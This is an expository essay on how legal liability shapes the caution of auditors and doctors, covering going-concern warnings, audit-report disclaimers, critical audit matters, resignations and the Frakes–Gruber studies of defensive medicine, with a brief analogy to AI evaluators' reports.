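Suppose a false alarm costs an auditor 1 and a lawsuit over a missed failure costs 20. If the chance of a lawsuit after a miss rises from 10% to 50%, the auditor's threshold for issuing a warning falls from a 33% chance of failure to 9%. If it rises from 80% to 100%, the threshold falls only from 6% to 5%. Large audit firms that already expect a lawsuit after almost every miss therefore can't become much more cautious. A national reform that makes lawsuits much less likely could still affect them a great deal.

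### What a warning buys the auditor

Auditors have a financial reason to warn more readily if a warning protects them in court. In Palmorose's sample of 655 bankruptcies, someone sued the auditor in slightly under 20% of them. Among companies whose auditors were not sued, 58% had a modified report on their last accounts, compared with 36% of those whose auditors were sued. About 70% of the lawsuits involved only unmodified reports, and these led to the highest payments. In the 10% that involved only modified reports, auditors either paid the lowest settlements or had the most cases dismissed.

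Some of that apparent protection may not come from the warnings themselves. The companies in the lawsuits were much larger, with median assets of $244 million against $39 million for companies without litigation over their accounts. Among the companies in the lawsuits, 46% also showed evidence of fraud, such as action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), while only 1% of the others had faced SEC action. Fraud can make a failing company look healthy, so an auditor may fail to warn and then be sued largely because of the fraud. A late warning also offers limited protection, because over 80% of the lawsuits either covered more than the last annual accounts or did not concern them at all.

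Still, even partial protection is valuable when lawsuits are so costly. Palmrose found that cases that were dismissed or ended without payment by the auditor lasted 3.7 years on average. By defence lawyers' rule of thumb of $1 million a year, defeating a weak claim cost $3.7 million.

Auditing researchers treat a lower threshold for warnings as an ordinary way to manage the risk of litigation. *Client Conservatism and Auditor-Client Contracting* (DeFond, Lim and Zang, 2016) lists it alongside more audit work, higher fees and resignation. The paper cites work by Kaplan and Williams showing that a warning before bankruptcy reduces both an auditor's exposure to litigation and the size of settlements. It also found that, among American companies between 2000 and 2010, auditors of those that recorded bad news more promptly were sued less often and gave fewer warnings. The warning rates for the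 least and most prompt tenths of companies differed by 1.7 or 2.8 percentage points, depending on the measure of promptness, when auditors warned only 8.4% or 3.3% of companies overall. Prompt companies may also be safer in other ways, but a statistical breakdown suggested that the lower risk of litigation explained part of the difference.

Auditors can slant their reports without intending to. In an experiment Blay published in 2005, auditors who faced a high risk of litigation read information about a struggling client as a worse sign for its survival, while those who feared losing the client read it more favourably. An auditor could therefore become sincerely more pessimistic about every client without getting better at telling which ones will fail. This also makes it hard to identify defensive warnings by asking auditors why they gave them.

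Besides issuing warnings, auditors can hedge by adding other cautious wording. The law firm RPC, in *Auditors face liability risk in longer going concern reviews*, suggests that auditors asked by third parties to look further ahead might add wording about the greater uncertainty.

### Signs of better audits

Going-concern opinions are only part of an auditor's work. Liability might also lead auditors to check the accounts more thoroughly and insist on corrections, and a fair amount of evidence suggests that it does.

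Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) studied companies around the time they first sold shares to the public. Audits for the offering itself come under the Securities Act of 1933, which imposes very tough liability on auditors. Later audits come under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and investors who sue under its main provision have to prove that the auditor intended to deceive. Auditors charged more under the 1933 Act, and the accounts were more conservative, as measured by abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received or paid in cash, such as sales on credit. They are abnormal if they are larger or smaller than the company's ordinary business would explain, and large positive ones suggest that managers are inflating profits. According to Chang's summary, abnormal accruals were lower under the 1933 Act, and mostly negative.

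This may be higher audit quality, as many researchers would call it. But if auditors had only become better at finding distortions, abnormal accruals should have moved closer to zero. Instead, they were mostly negative, which suggests that some profits may have been understated. DeFond and colleagues note that auditors are sued mainly for allowing overstatements, so lower reported profits are safer for an auditor whether or not they are accurate. The higher fees could pay for more work, compensate the auditor for more risk, or be a client's attempt to obtain a lenient audit.

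Evidence from insurers is similarly hard to interpret. Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, analysed 3,107 estimates that American property and casualty insurers made of the claims they still had to pay. According to Chang, struggling insurers set aside more money where state law exposed auditors to more liability. This protects policyholders if the insurers had been setting aside too little, but otherwise it only makes the accounts more pessimistic.

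Misstatements are a more convincing measure because they are errors in the accounts, not just signs of caution. Chang reports that Lennox and Li (2014) found fewer misstatements among an accounting firm's clients after a lawsuit against the firm. The effect was stronger in the local offices whose work had led to the lawsuits. Schmidt (2009) found that sued offices took longer to complete their audits and allowed less inflation of profits. Al-Hadi and colleagues (2023) found that companies in American states with stricter liability had to correct their published accounts less often.

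These results suggest that auditors did more than hedge, since longer audits and fewer errors are hard to explain by a change in wording. But a lawsuit often follows an unusually bad period, and an office may improve afterwards simply because its luck returns to normal. Comparing sued offices with others at the same firm doesn't solve this, since the sued offices are the ones that had the bad luck. The error counts also include only errors that someone found.

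Lenders seem to value auditor liability. Chy, Franco and Su (2021) found that when American states made auditors more liable, the auditors' clients became more likely to get bank loans, and the loans were larger. Banks may have trusted the accounts more, or they may have valued the chance to recover their losses from the auditor, which would make the audit more like insurance.

Not every study found better accounts where liability was greater. According to Chang's summary, Li, Qi and Zhang (2024) found that auditors in areas with more liberal federal judges gave more warnings and charged higher fees, but the quality of the accounts stayed the same. Pure hedging would produce similar results, although the extra warnings could still have been accurate.

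Reducing auditors' personal liability has had mixed effects. When British and Japanese accounting firms changed from ordinary partnerships, whose partners can lose their own savings, to limited liability partnerships, researchers found no significant effect on abnormal accruals or modified opinions. In China, auditors who changed to limited liability companies became less likely to modify their opinions. Lee and Mande (2003) found that American auditors restrained abnormal accruals less after the Reform Act, so some of the extra misses after 1995 may have come from laxer audits as well as a higher threshold.

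### Partners whom investors had sued

Chang's study is the most direct test here of whether a lawsuit improves an individual auditor's judgment. In Taiwan, two partners sign each public company's audit report and are personally liable for it, so researchers can follow the same people before and after a lawsuit. The non-profit Securities and Futures Investors Protection Center brings nearly all investor class actions there. By August 2024 it had closed 40 cases over false accounts or share prospectuses, 31 of which had auditors among the defendants.

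Chang left out the companies that had led to the lawsuits and compared how accurately partners warned about their other struggling clients. The last column below applies the earlier threshold model to these figures. In that model, d measures how well an auditor tells failing companies from survivors.

| Partners who signed the report | Failing companies warned | Surviving companies warned | Implied d |
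|---|---|---|---|
| Never sued | 43 of 104 (41%) | 2.4% | 1.8 |
| Not yet sued | 41 of 100 (41%) | 3.5% | 1.6 |
| Already sued | 17 of 29 (59%) | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| Already sued, over a client that went bankrupt | 12 of 19 (63%) | 4.4% | 2.0 |
| Already sued, over a client that did not | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1.9% | 2.1 |

After a lawsuit, audit partners warned about more of the companies that were about to fail, and false alarms did not rise. Lowering the threshold for a warning would by itself have increased false alarms, so partners seem to have become better at telling which companies would fail. Chang concludes that they learned from their mistakes about failing companies and rejects the idea that they merely became more conservative.

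The improvement amounts to only five companies, though. If the partners had kept warning 41% of failing companies after they were sued, they would have warned about 12 of the 29. The simple difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It becomes significant when Chang adjusts for the characteristics of the auditors and companies, but this adjustment fits 17 variables, plus terms for years and industries, to only 233 bankruptcies. It also implies that being sued multiplied the odds of a warning by about 44, relative to partners who had not been sued. An estimate that large suggests that the model has too many variables for so few bankruptcies.

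Timing could also explain the results. Auditors issued warnings for only 27% of the companies that were about to fail in 1999 and 2000, in the aftermath of the Asian financial crisis, but for 52% of those in later years. Audits by partners who had already been sued came later, so they would look better even if lawsuits had no effect. Chang's adjustment accounts for the year, and the results hold when the first two years are left out, which makes this explanation less likely. The results also hold when the sample excludes partners who stopped auditing after a lawsuit.

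It is harder to tell whether partners learned from the lawsuit or from the problems that led to it, because the auditor usually knows that something went badly wrong by the time investors sue. Ahn and Jensen (2018) found, in a study that did not depend on lawsuits, that audit offices adjust their caution after their own misses and false alarms. In Taiwan, the improvement was clearest among partners whose client in the lawsuit had gone bankrupt, and the bankruptcy alone might have made them more alert to failure.

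The improvement was incomplete. Partners who were ever sued gave more false alarms than those who never were, both before and after the lawsuit. The slight fall from 3.5% to 3.1% was not statistically significant, and Chang found no significant fall when looking only at the first one, five or ten years after the lawsuit. Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni (2015) found similar persistence among Swedish partners, some of whom kept giving false alarms while others kept missing failures, so a partner's threshold for giving a warning may partly reflect temperament.

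The average may also have stayed steady because two groups changed in opposite directions. In the raw figures, partners sued over a client that had gone bankrupt gave more false alarms afterwards, while the other sued partners gave fewer. Both groups have a d of about 2, so in the model they differ almost entirely in their thresholds. But these changes in false-alarm rates disappear once Chang adjusts for other factors, and the figures for failing companies in the two groups are based on only 19 and 10 cases.

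Whole accounting firms seem to have improved too. After a firm's first lawsuit, its partners warned about 46% of failing clients, up from 31% before. After adjustment, the fall in missed failures remained significant, while false alarms did not change significantly. Chang suggests that the firms had tightened their quality controls. If so, the lawsuit also affected auditors who had not been defendants, but most of the audits in this comparison come from the later years.

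False alarms did fall among one group of defendants, the partners who won in the district court. After the verdict, they issued warnings for 2.1% of surviving companies, and the drop remained after adjustment. The court's finding that they did not have to pay may have made them more willing to leave out a warning. Only three of the companies they audited after winning went bankrupt the next year, too few to tell whether the partners also began to miss more failures.

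## How auditors limit liability through wording and choice of work

A going-concern opinion requires auditors to judge a client's prospects, but they can also protect themselves without doing so. They can state who may rely on a report, point out in advance which parts of the accounts were hard to check, or avoid risky clients and tasks.

### Reports for shareholders only

In Britain, a dispute over a company that hired out construction machinery led the largest accounting firms to rewrite their audit reports. Royal Bank of Scotland was the main lender to the company, APC. The loan terms required APC to supply audited accounts within six months of each year-end, according to Mondaq's *Accountants' Liability Briefing* (2002). The auditors, Bannerman Johnstone Maclay, gave clean opinions on two sets of accounts, and the bank then lent more and bought a stake in the company. In 1998 APC went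 into receivership, owing the bank around £13 million. The bank sued the auditors, alleging that fraud had made the accounts wrong and that careful audits would have found it.

The bank had never told the auditors that it was relying on their work. The auditors asked the Scottish Court of Session to dismiss the claim, arguing that they could owe the bank a duty of care only if they had intended it to rely on the accounts. In July 2002 Lord Macfadyen refused, ruling that it was enough that they knew who would receive the accounts and for what purpose, and that the bank was likely to rely on them. The auditors also objected that they had to issue their reports, whoever might read them. The judge replied that they could have sent the bank a disclaimer, and that since they had not, a court could infer that they had accepted responsibility. His ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide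 whether the audits were careless. The auditors' appeal failed in 2005.

The judge's remark about a disclaimer showed every other auditor an easy defence. Mondaq's briefing from November 2002 raised the possibility of a standard disclaimer in every audit report but said it would be "a difficult decision to take politically". PricewaterhouseCoopers decided to use one the next month. Ernst & Young followed, and the other two Big Four firms, KPMG and Deloitte, confirmed that they would do the same once their professional body had published guidance in January 2003, as Accountancy Age's *Big Four limit audit liability* reported.

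*The Audit Report and Auditors' Duty of Care to Third Parties* (2003, updated 2018), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), recommends a paragraph that addresses the report solely to the company's members (its shareholders) as a body. The paragraph adds that the auditors "do not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and those members. ICAEW recommends the same words in the same position in audit reports generally, which makes the paragraph about as purely defensive as a caveat can be. It does tell a lender its legal position, and a lender that wants more can offer to pay for its own report.

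Accountants disagreed about whether the paragraph made audits less valuable. ICAEW argues that it doesn't, because auditors still have to follow the same standards and owe the same duties to the company, and the Companies Act 2006 mostly prevents them from limiting those duties. *The Use of Disclaimers in Audit Reports*, from the rival Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), accepts specific disclaimers in exceptional cases but discourages standard ones. It argues that standard disclaimers could devalue the report and that auditors who do the work properly shouldn't need them. It adds that the SEC bars such disclaimers from audit reports that foreign companies file with it.

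ACCA also asked an insurance broker, who expected the new wording to have no direct effect on auditors' liability insurance premiums. That suggests the broker did not expect the wording to prevent many claims, although no court had yet upheld such a clause. Neither ICAEW nor ACCA offered evidence on whether firms audited less carefully after adopting the wording.

#### Barclays and the hotel group

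*Barclays Bank v Grant Thornton* (2015) was the first case to test one of these clauses in an auditor's report, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Grant Thornton granted summary judgment on auditors’ negligence claim* (2015), an account by the winning side's barristers. Von Essen Hotels had a £250 million loan facility from Barclays and Lloyds, with conditions about its finances. Fieldfisher's *Triumph Of The Disclaimer* (2015) explains that the group hired Grant Thornton for two audits not required by company law, so that Barclays could check whether the group was meeting those conditions. Two of the group's employees had allegedly falsified the figures. When the group collapsed, Barclays sued Grant Thornton for failing to notice.

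The reports were two pages long, with the disclaimer on the first page. Grant Thornton denied negligence but asked for judgment without a trial based on the disclaimer alone, and Mr Justice Cooke granted it. According to CMS's *Effect of disclaimer clause in audit report*, he clearly thought the auditors could have owed Barclays a duty of care without the clause, since they expected the bank to receive the reports. But Barclays had neither hired nor paid them, and he described the bank as "seeking a free ride".

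The judge also held that the clause was reasonable, as the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires when someone excludes liability for negligence. *Barclays v Grant Thornton* (Park, 2015) quotes his comment that "sophisticated bankers can be expected to read documents put before them". A consumer or a small business might have had a better argument against the clause.

The hotel group had commissioned the audits for Barclays, but Barclays still had no claim. As in *Hedley Byrne*, the court never had to consider whether the work was any good. Fieldfisher advised banks to have reports addressed to them, negotiate over disclaimers and take security for their loans. A bank that follows this advice may be better informed, because it can ask an auditor to examine what it needs to know.

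A disclaimer's protection has limits. In *Amathus Drinks v EAGK* (2023), accountants relied on a very similar disclaimer and on the Barclays ruling, but the High Court let the claim go to trial, as Mondaq's *Negligence claim against accountants can proceed to trial despite contractual disclaimer* reports. These accountants had dealt directly and extensively with the people who later sued them. ICAEW had already told its members to avoid any conduct that might look inconsistent with the disclaimer. That advice gives a cautious auditor a reason to say as little as possible to lenders, which could deprive them of information that the disclaimer does not restrict.

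Otherwise, lenders mainly lost a possible claim for compensation. They probably placed some value on it, since American banks lent more to companies whose auditors had become more liable. Auditors also had one less reason to be careful, but shareholders and the company could still sue them, so the effect on audits may have been small.

### Naming the difficult areas

Since 2019, auditors of the largest companies on American stock markets have had to describe "critical audit matters", which are those that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment, and explain how the audit dealt with them. British auditors of listed companies report "key audit matters", the ones they consider most significant in the audit. A bank's auditor might name the estimate of future loan losses, explain that it depends on unemployment forecasts, and describe how the audit team checked those forecasts.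 This would be a calibrated caveat because it is specific to the bank's business and would not apply to a supermarket, for example.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, introduced the American rule so that investors would know more of what auditors know. Cornerstone Research's *Will PCAOB's New Audit Rule Trigger Shareholder Litigation* (2022) notes that companies and auditors expected the rule to increase the risk of lawsuits. An investor's lawyer could argue that the auditor knew exactly where the danger was and missed it anyway, though the auditor's lawyer could reply that the investor also knew where the danger was.

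#### Who gets the blame

Steven Kachelmeier and colleagues had lawyers, financial analysts and business students read mock audit reports with and without critical audit matters. The University of Texas at Austin's *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016) describes an early version of the work. Readers had less confidence in the part of the accounts that the auditor had singled out as a critical audit matter, but the same confidence in the accounts as a whole. When that part turned out to be wrong, they held the auditor less responsible than for an error elsewhere. Kachelmeier compared the disclosure to a product warning, in that it shifts some of the risk from the auditor to the reader.

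Other experiments had similar results. In *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes*, Brasel and colleagues (2016) found that mock jurors judged auditors less harshly after a relevant disclosure, but only when the error would otherwise have been hard to foresee. *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment* describes two more experiments, both about fraud that emerged after a clean audit opinion. In these, disclosing a critical audit matter about the disputed area also reduced blame.

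Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016), in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision*, found the opposite. They varied whether the auditor had disclosed a critical audit matter and whether the accounting rule was precise or left room for judgment. Disclosing a critical audit matter weakened the protection that a precise rule gave the auditor, much as an imprecise rule did. Suppose a precise rule lets a company keep a lease off its balance sheet if the lease covers less than 75% of the equipment's life, and this one covers 74%. Jurors may be reluctant to find negligence because they feel the auditor could hardly have objected. But if the auditor has described the lease as a matter of difficult judgment, jurors may think the auditor had a choice.

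The disagreement therefore comes partly from the kind of error the jurors had to judge. In a second experiment, with students as mock jurors, *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty* (Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues, 2020) compared disclosures about uncertain measurements with disclosures about classification. The reduction in blame came from the disclosures about measurement. An estimate of loan losses can turn out badly even if everyone did their best, so a warning about it seems fair. A warning that a lease was hard to classify gives investors little information about what could go wrong, and may only draw attention to the auditor's decision.

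This doesn't explain every result. In *Effects of the concept release on the auditor's reporting model*, mock jurors found against the auditor more often when the audit report contained a paragraph emphasising a particular matter, whether or not that matter was the one that later went wrong. The size of the damages did not depend on what the paragraph discussed. Perhaps jurors took any such paragraph as a sign that the auditor had doubts about the company and should have investigated further.

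Real trials would add uncertainty, because lawyers on each side would tell jurors what to make of the disclosure. Peecher and Zhou (2025), in *The Litigator's Lens*, describe interviews with 39 lawyers, trial consultants and expert witnesses who averaged 31 years in audit litigation. Investors' lawyers prefer a simple, emotional case that the auditor should have caught the problem, while the defence has to teach jurors what an audit involves. Either side could use a critical audit matter to support its case.

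Disclosures could also affect whether anyone sues. In *Effect of audit report disclosure on auditor litigation risk*, Mong and Roebuck (2005) asked 69 advanced law students and 18 people who worked in corporate liquidation whether they would sue an auditor. Participants were less inclined to sue if the audit report had drawn attention to doubts about the company's survival. A description of the audit work made no significant difference, although participants, particularly the liquidators, said it mattered to them. With only 87 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. If the result holds generally, warning readers protects auditors more than describing careful work does, and liability would encourage auditors to warn.

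Portland State University recommends using disclosure this way, calling a critical audit matter about going concern a "strategic tool to reduce liability exposure". The recommendation follows experiments in which a company failed without a formal warning from its auditor, and such a disclosure reduced the blame on the auditor. This would work like the caveat in the threshold model if clients mind the disclosure less than a formal warning of failure.

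#### What investors learned

Investors seem to have learned a little from critical audit matters. Burke and colleagues (2023) found that the American disclosures mostly repeated what the market already knew, but that share prices fell when an auditor named a matter investors had not expected. Companies also rewrote the notes to their accounts in anticipation of the disclosures, with little effect on the market (results summarised in the American Accounting Association's *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*).

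Longer disclosures may also have alarmed some readers. *Critical Audit Matters* (2022) examined the first American disclosures, from July 2019 to May 2020, and found that companies with longer ones had more volatile share prices. The study raises the possibility that investors mistook length for a sign of risk, but companies that are hard to audit may really be riskier, and the period ended during the market turmoil of the early pandemic.

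Critical audit matters warned most readers about things they could already have known, and only the unexpected ones clearly added information. Auditors included these disclosures because a regulator required them, not because of liability, and many were nervous about them. Liability could still influence which matters auditors name and how candidly they describe them.

### Choosing clients and tasks

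Auditors can also limit their liability by resigning from risky clients. *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations* (Krishnan and Krishnan, 1997) compared American companies whose auditors had resigned with companies that had dismissed theirs, and found that litigation risk was higher where the auditor had resigned. *Auditor Resignations* (Shu, 2000) found that auditors were more likely to resign as a client's legal risk increased. Avoiding lawsuits is an obvious motive, but the companies most likely to be sued are often those with unreliable accounts or uncooperative managers, and an auditor that can't get the evidence it needs may be right to resign.

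Investors can learn something from an auditor's resignation, because companies with publicly traded shares have to announce it. In Britain, the auditor may also have to file a statement of the circumstances. But investors lose that auditor's examination, and the replacement may be a smaller firm. The riskiest companies could therefore end up with the auditors who have the least to lose.

Peecher and Zhou advise auditors to consider where a trial would take place before they accept a client, because educated jurors with business experience are more likely to follow the defence, and some juries favour a local company over an outside firm. They don't recommend dropping every risky client, but two companies with equally doubtful accounts could find it easier or harder to hire an auditor depending on the jury pool near their headquarters.

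#### Comfort letters

Auditors can also keep a client but promise less. When a company sells shares or bonds, the investment banks managing the sale ask its auditor for a comfort letter on whether the company's finances have deteriorated since the last audit. The auditor does far less work for this letter than for an audit, mainly reading recent figures and board minutes and questioning managers. It can then give negative assurance, as in a limited assurance report, by stating that it noticed no fall in sales or rise in debt, for example.

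Under American standards, the auditor can give this assurance about recent changes only if fewer than 135 days have passed since the end of the last period it audited or reviewed. After that, it may report only its procedures and findings, as in an agreed-upon procedures engagement. Some limit makes sense because old accounts are a poorer basis for any conclusion, but the cut-off is the same for a stable water company as for a start-up running out of cash.

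The banks gain some information from the letter, and if investors later sue them, they can use it as evidence that they made proper enquiries. The investors who buy the shares normally don't see the letter.

#### How far ahead to look

British auditors are debating how far ahead they should look. They have to assess whether a company can stay in business for at least 12 months after its accounts are approved, and if management's own assessment covers a longer period, theirs must cover the same period. Companies increasingly look 15 months or more ahead, often because regulators or trade bodies want reassurance about their finances, according to ICAEW's *Going concern assessment extension requests* (2026). Some of these outsiders also ask the auditor to state the longer period in its report.

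ICAEW says forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they go, so an auditor asked to look further ahead has to do more work and may not find enough evidence. This problem would exist even if nobody could sue. But ICAEW also warns that an auditor who agrees to the request may take on a duty of care to whoever made it, and that a disclaimer limiting the auditor's responsibility to shareholders may not protect the auditor. An auditor who refuses can always cite the unreliable forecasts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the fear of a lawsuit contributed.

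ICAEW and RPC both suggest a general caution about the greater uncertainty, but such a caution would be true of every company. A reader would learn much more from a statement that the company must repay a large loan in month 14 and has not yet arranged the money, though the auditor would have to investigate before writing it.

ICAEW also suggests a separate contract with the outsider who wants the assurance, which RPC sees as a way to define precisely what the auditor will do and for whom. The auditor would then owe that outsider a duty, but for an agreed piece of work. A regulator could get a better answer this way than from a general caution in the audit report, although other readers might never see that answer. ICAEW says an auditor may have to withdraw from the audit as a last resort. Investors would then lose the auditor's work on the first 12 months as well.

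A revised international standard on going concern takes effect on 15 December 2026. FM magazine's *IAASB issues going concern guidance for stakeholders* reports that the standard requires auditors to evaluate an assessment covering at least 12 months from the approval of the accounts. Anyone who wants an auditor's view beyond those 12 months will still have to negotiate for it.

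## Defensive medicine: extra tests, hedged readings and avoided patients

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly to avoid a lawsuit. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former agency of the US Congress, counted care as defensive only when doctors acted "primarily (but not solely)" because of concern about liability, according to *Defensive Medicine*, a case report and review. A scan ordered partly out of worry for the patient can therefore still count, if concern about liability was the main reason for it.

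Defensive medicine takes two forms. Doctors may provide extra care of little value, such as a scan for someone who almost certainly doesn't need it, a precautionary night in hospital or another specialist's opinion. Researchers often call this "assurance behaviour", a term unrelated to the levels of assurance in an audit report. Doctors may also avoid risk by declining difficult procedures or patients who seem likely to sue, much as auditors drop risky clients.

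If liability made certifiers run more tests, it would appear to be working as lawmakers intended. Medical evidence can help show whether extra tests benefit patients, because hospital records include both the number of tests patients had and what happened to them afterwards.

### What doctors say

In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including emergency medicine, obstetrics and radiology (Newswise, *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*). Of the roughly 820 doctors who answered, 93% said they practised defensive medicine and 92% ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals (Fox News, *Doctors malpractice fears hurt health care*). Some also avoided patients with complex medical problems (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May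 Hurt Americans' Access*, 2005).

Several large insurers had just left Pennsylvania and premiums had shot up, so these doctors were unusually worried. They may also have hoped that lawmakers would restrict lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to report a serious problem. But surveys elsewhere found similar results. More than 80% of doctors in a Massachusetts survey reported defensive practice, according to *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims*. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of Turkish emergency doctors, reports that a meta-analysis put the worldwide share at about three-quarters.

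Extra testing seems to be more common than avoidance. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* summarises a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced a claim. About 36% said they now ordered more tests, while 22% avoided certain patients and 20% avoided certain procedures.

These surveys show that many doctors practise defensive medicine, but not how often they do it. The Pennsylvania figure covers doctors who practised defensively "sometimes or often", so it counts a doctor who orders one needless scan a month along with one who orders several a day. It is also hard to separate fear of lawsuits from other motives. In a survey of American emergency doctors described in *Why clinicians overtest*, 97% said they ordered advanced scans they thought unnecessary, because they feared both a lawsuit and missing an unlikely diagnosis. Doctors might still fear missing a diagnosis even if nobody could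 sue them.

### Patients who could not sue

The US Military Health System makes it possible to study how doctors treat patients who cannot sue. It insures people on active duty, their dependants and retirees. It treats some of them in military hospitals on bases and pays civilian hospitals to treat others. Under federal law, active-duty patients cannot sue over care from active-duty doctors on a base. Their dependants can sue over the same care, and everyone can sue a civilian hospital.

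Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this rule to estimate how liability affects hospital care. They measured the difference between the care soldiers received in military and civilian hospitals, then subtracted the same difference for people who could sue in either place. They subtracted it because military hospitals might treat all their patients less intensively. They compared each group across hospitals, rather than soldiers directly with dependants, to account for differences in the two groups' health and needs.

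An appendix by Frakes and Gruber gives enough detail to follow the calculation for active-duty patients and dependants of all ages. The figures below show the amount of treatment per hospital stay, with dependants in civilian hospitals set at 100. They are adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, other illnesses and military pay grade.

| | Civilian hospital | Military hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
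| Dependants | 100 | 95 | −5% |
| Active-duty patients | 102 | 92 (could not sue) | −9% |

Dependants received 5% less treatment in military hospitals than in civilian ones. They could sue in both, so something other than liability must explain that gap. Active-duty patients received 9% less, and the difference of about 4 percentage points is the estimated effect of immunity from lawsuits. The study's main estimate, which covers a slightly different group of patients, is a 5% reduction in inpatient spending.

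#### When base hospitals closed

Soldiers with unusually complicated illnesses might go to civilian specialists, which would make civilian care look more intensive for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber therefore also studied the closure of 15 military hospitals between 2003 and 2013, most of them part of a national programme of base closures. The closures forced some patients into civilian hospitals regardless of their health, and gave the soldiers among them the right to sue.

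After a military hospital closed, the amount of treatment that active-duty patients in the area received rose by about 3% to 4% relative to other patients. The increase came within a year, as patients moved to civilian hospitals. Leaving out any one of the closed hospitals did not change the findings.

But this change seems too large for liability alone to explain. A closure moved only about 13 in every 100 active-duty stays out of military hospitals, so the right to sue would have had to increase treatment in those stays by roughly a quarter to account for the whole change. The estimates also vary with the method. For patients of all ages, the simple comparison gives an effect of 4% to 5%, but using distance to the nearest base hospital to predict where patients went gives 10% to 13%. For conditions that cannot wait, which the study identified by how many patients arrived at weekends, both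 methods give about 2% to 4%. All these estimates show an increase, so liability probably did increase treatment, but 5% is only a rough figure.

#### Fewer tests, similar outcomes

Most of the difference came from diagnosis. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that patients who could not sue had 22% fewer diagnostic tests. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm from this in deaths or hospital readmissions. The extra tests that liability produced therefore seem to have done little to improve these outcomes.

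That does not prove the tests were useless. Only 0.47% of patients died within 90 days and 0.84% within a year, so a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. A rise in 90-day deaths to 0.50% would mean one more death in about 3,300 stays. Deaths and readmissions are also indirect measures of missed diagnoses. A scan that finds a slow-growing tumour may not affect either within a year, though it could save a life later.

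Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", which seems fair. They assume that if soldiers had the same legal rights as other patients, moving from a military to a civilian hospital would have changed both groups' care by the same percentage. This assumption could be wrong if, for example, military doctors were under particular pressure to return soldiers to duty quickly. NBER adds that military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, and that soldiers are healthier than the general population. Doctors elsewhere might therefore respond more or less strongly to liability.

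The study also provides little evidence about avoidance, since it covers only patients admitted to a hospital. If every nearby surgeon refused a patient, that patient would not appear in the records.

*Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, describes the effect on American health spending as real but limited. This is compatible with the surveys, because nearly every doctor could practise some defensive medicine without it accounting for much of total spending.

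### When liability means less treatment

Studies of childbirth found the opposite. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) used the same legal rule and found that doctors who were immune from lawsuits performed more caesareans and treated mothers more intensively. The increase in caesareans was about 4%, according to MIT News. The study used hospital closures and also compared births to the same mother, which removes any lasting differences between women who choose different hospitals. It found no measurable harm to patients from immunity. Frakes and Gruber again call the evidence suggestive.

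Gruber attributes this to doctors' fear of two kinds of mistake: failing to do something necessary and doing something harmful. A blood test rarely injures anyone, so a doctor worried about lawsuits has little reason not to order it. A caesarean is major surgery, and a patient can sue if it goes wrong. A doctor who fears that lawsuit more than one over a delayed caesarean will operate less often, and in this case liability led doctors to avoid a procedure rather than take extra care.

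Other studies of childbirth have reached different conclusions. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes, 2012), an earlier paper with the same main title, used changes in American state laws and found no evidence that liability substantially increased caesareans. But it found that doctors performed fewer episiotomies (surgical cuts to widen the birth canal) after states capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering. Newborns' health did not change, so some of the earlier episiotomies may have been defensive.

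*Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a review of research on caesareans, includes several studies that point in the opposite direction from the military study. In one American study, 17.2% of clinicians who had faced a lawsuit recommended a caesarean, compared with 11.3% of the others. Another found that lawsuits had only a modest effect on the obstetricians sued and their colleagues. Clinicians who have faced lawsuits may differ from others in their patients or training, so comparing the two groups provides weaker evidence than the military study. But the military study covers one health system, and the balance between the two fears could be different elsewhere.

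An AI evaluator's warning would be more like a caesarean than a blood test if the developer could sue over an unfavourable report.

### Whether liability improves care

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, reviewed 37 studies of liability and the quality of care. Some studies appear more than once in the table because they measured several outcomes.

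| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Limited or partial evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. This narrow wording is appropriate because a study that finds no association may have been too small to detect one, and counting studies gives weak and strong ones equal weight. The studies also compare more liability with less, mostly among doctors who could all be sued, so they cannot show how doctors would behave if nobody had ever been able to sue them.

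*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, argues that the way the review measured liability may have biased it towards finding no effect. The review grouped together very different measures, such as insurance premiums, past claims and subtle changes in state law. Doctors often know little about the law and do not respond much to actual differences in their risk, so a change in the law may be a poor measure of the pressure they feel. The editorial also questions the direction of causation, because bad care leads to lawsuits. A place with many claims may therefore have worse doctors even if the claims are improving them.

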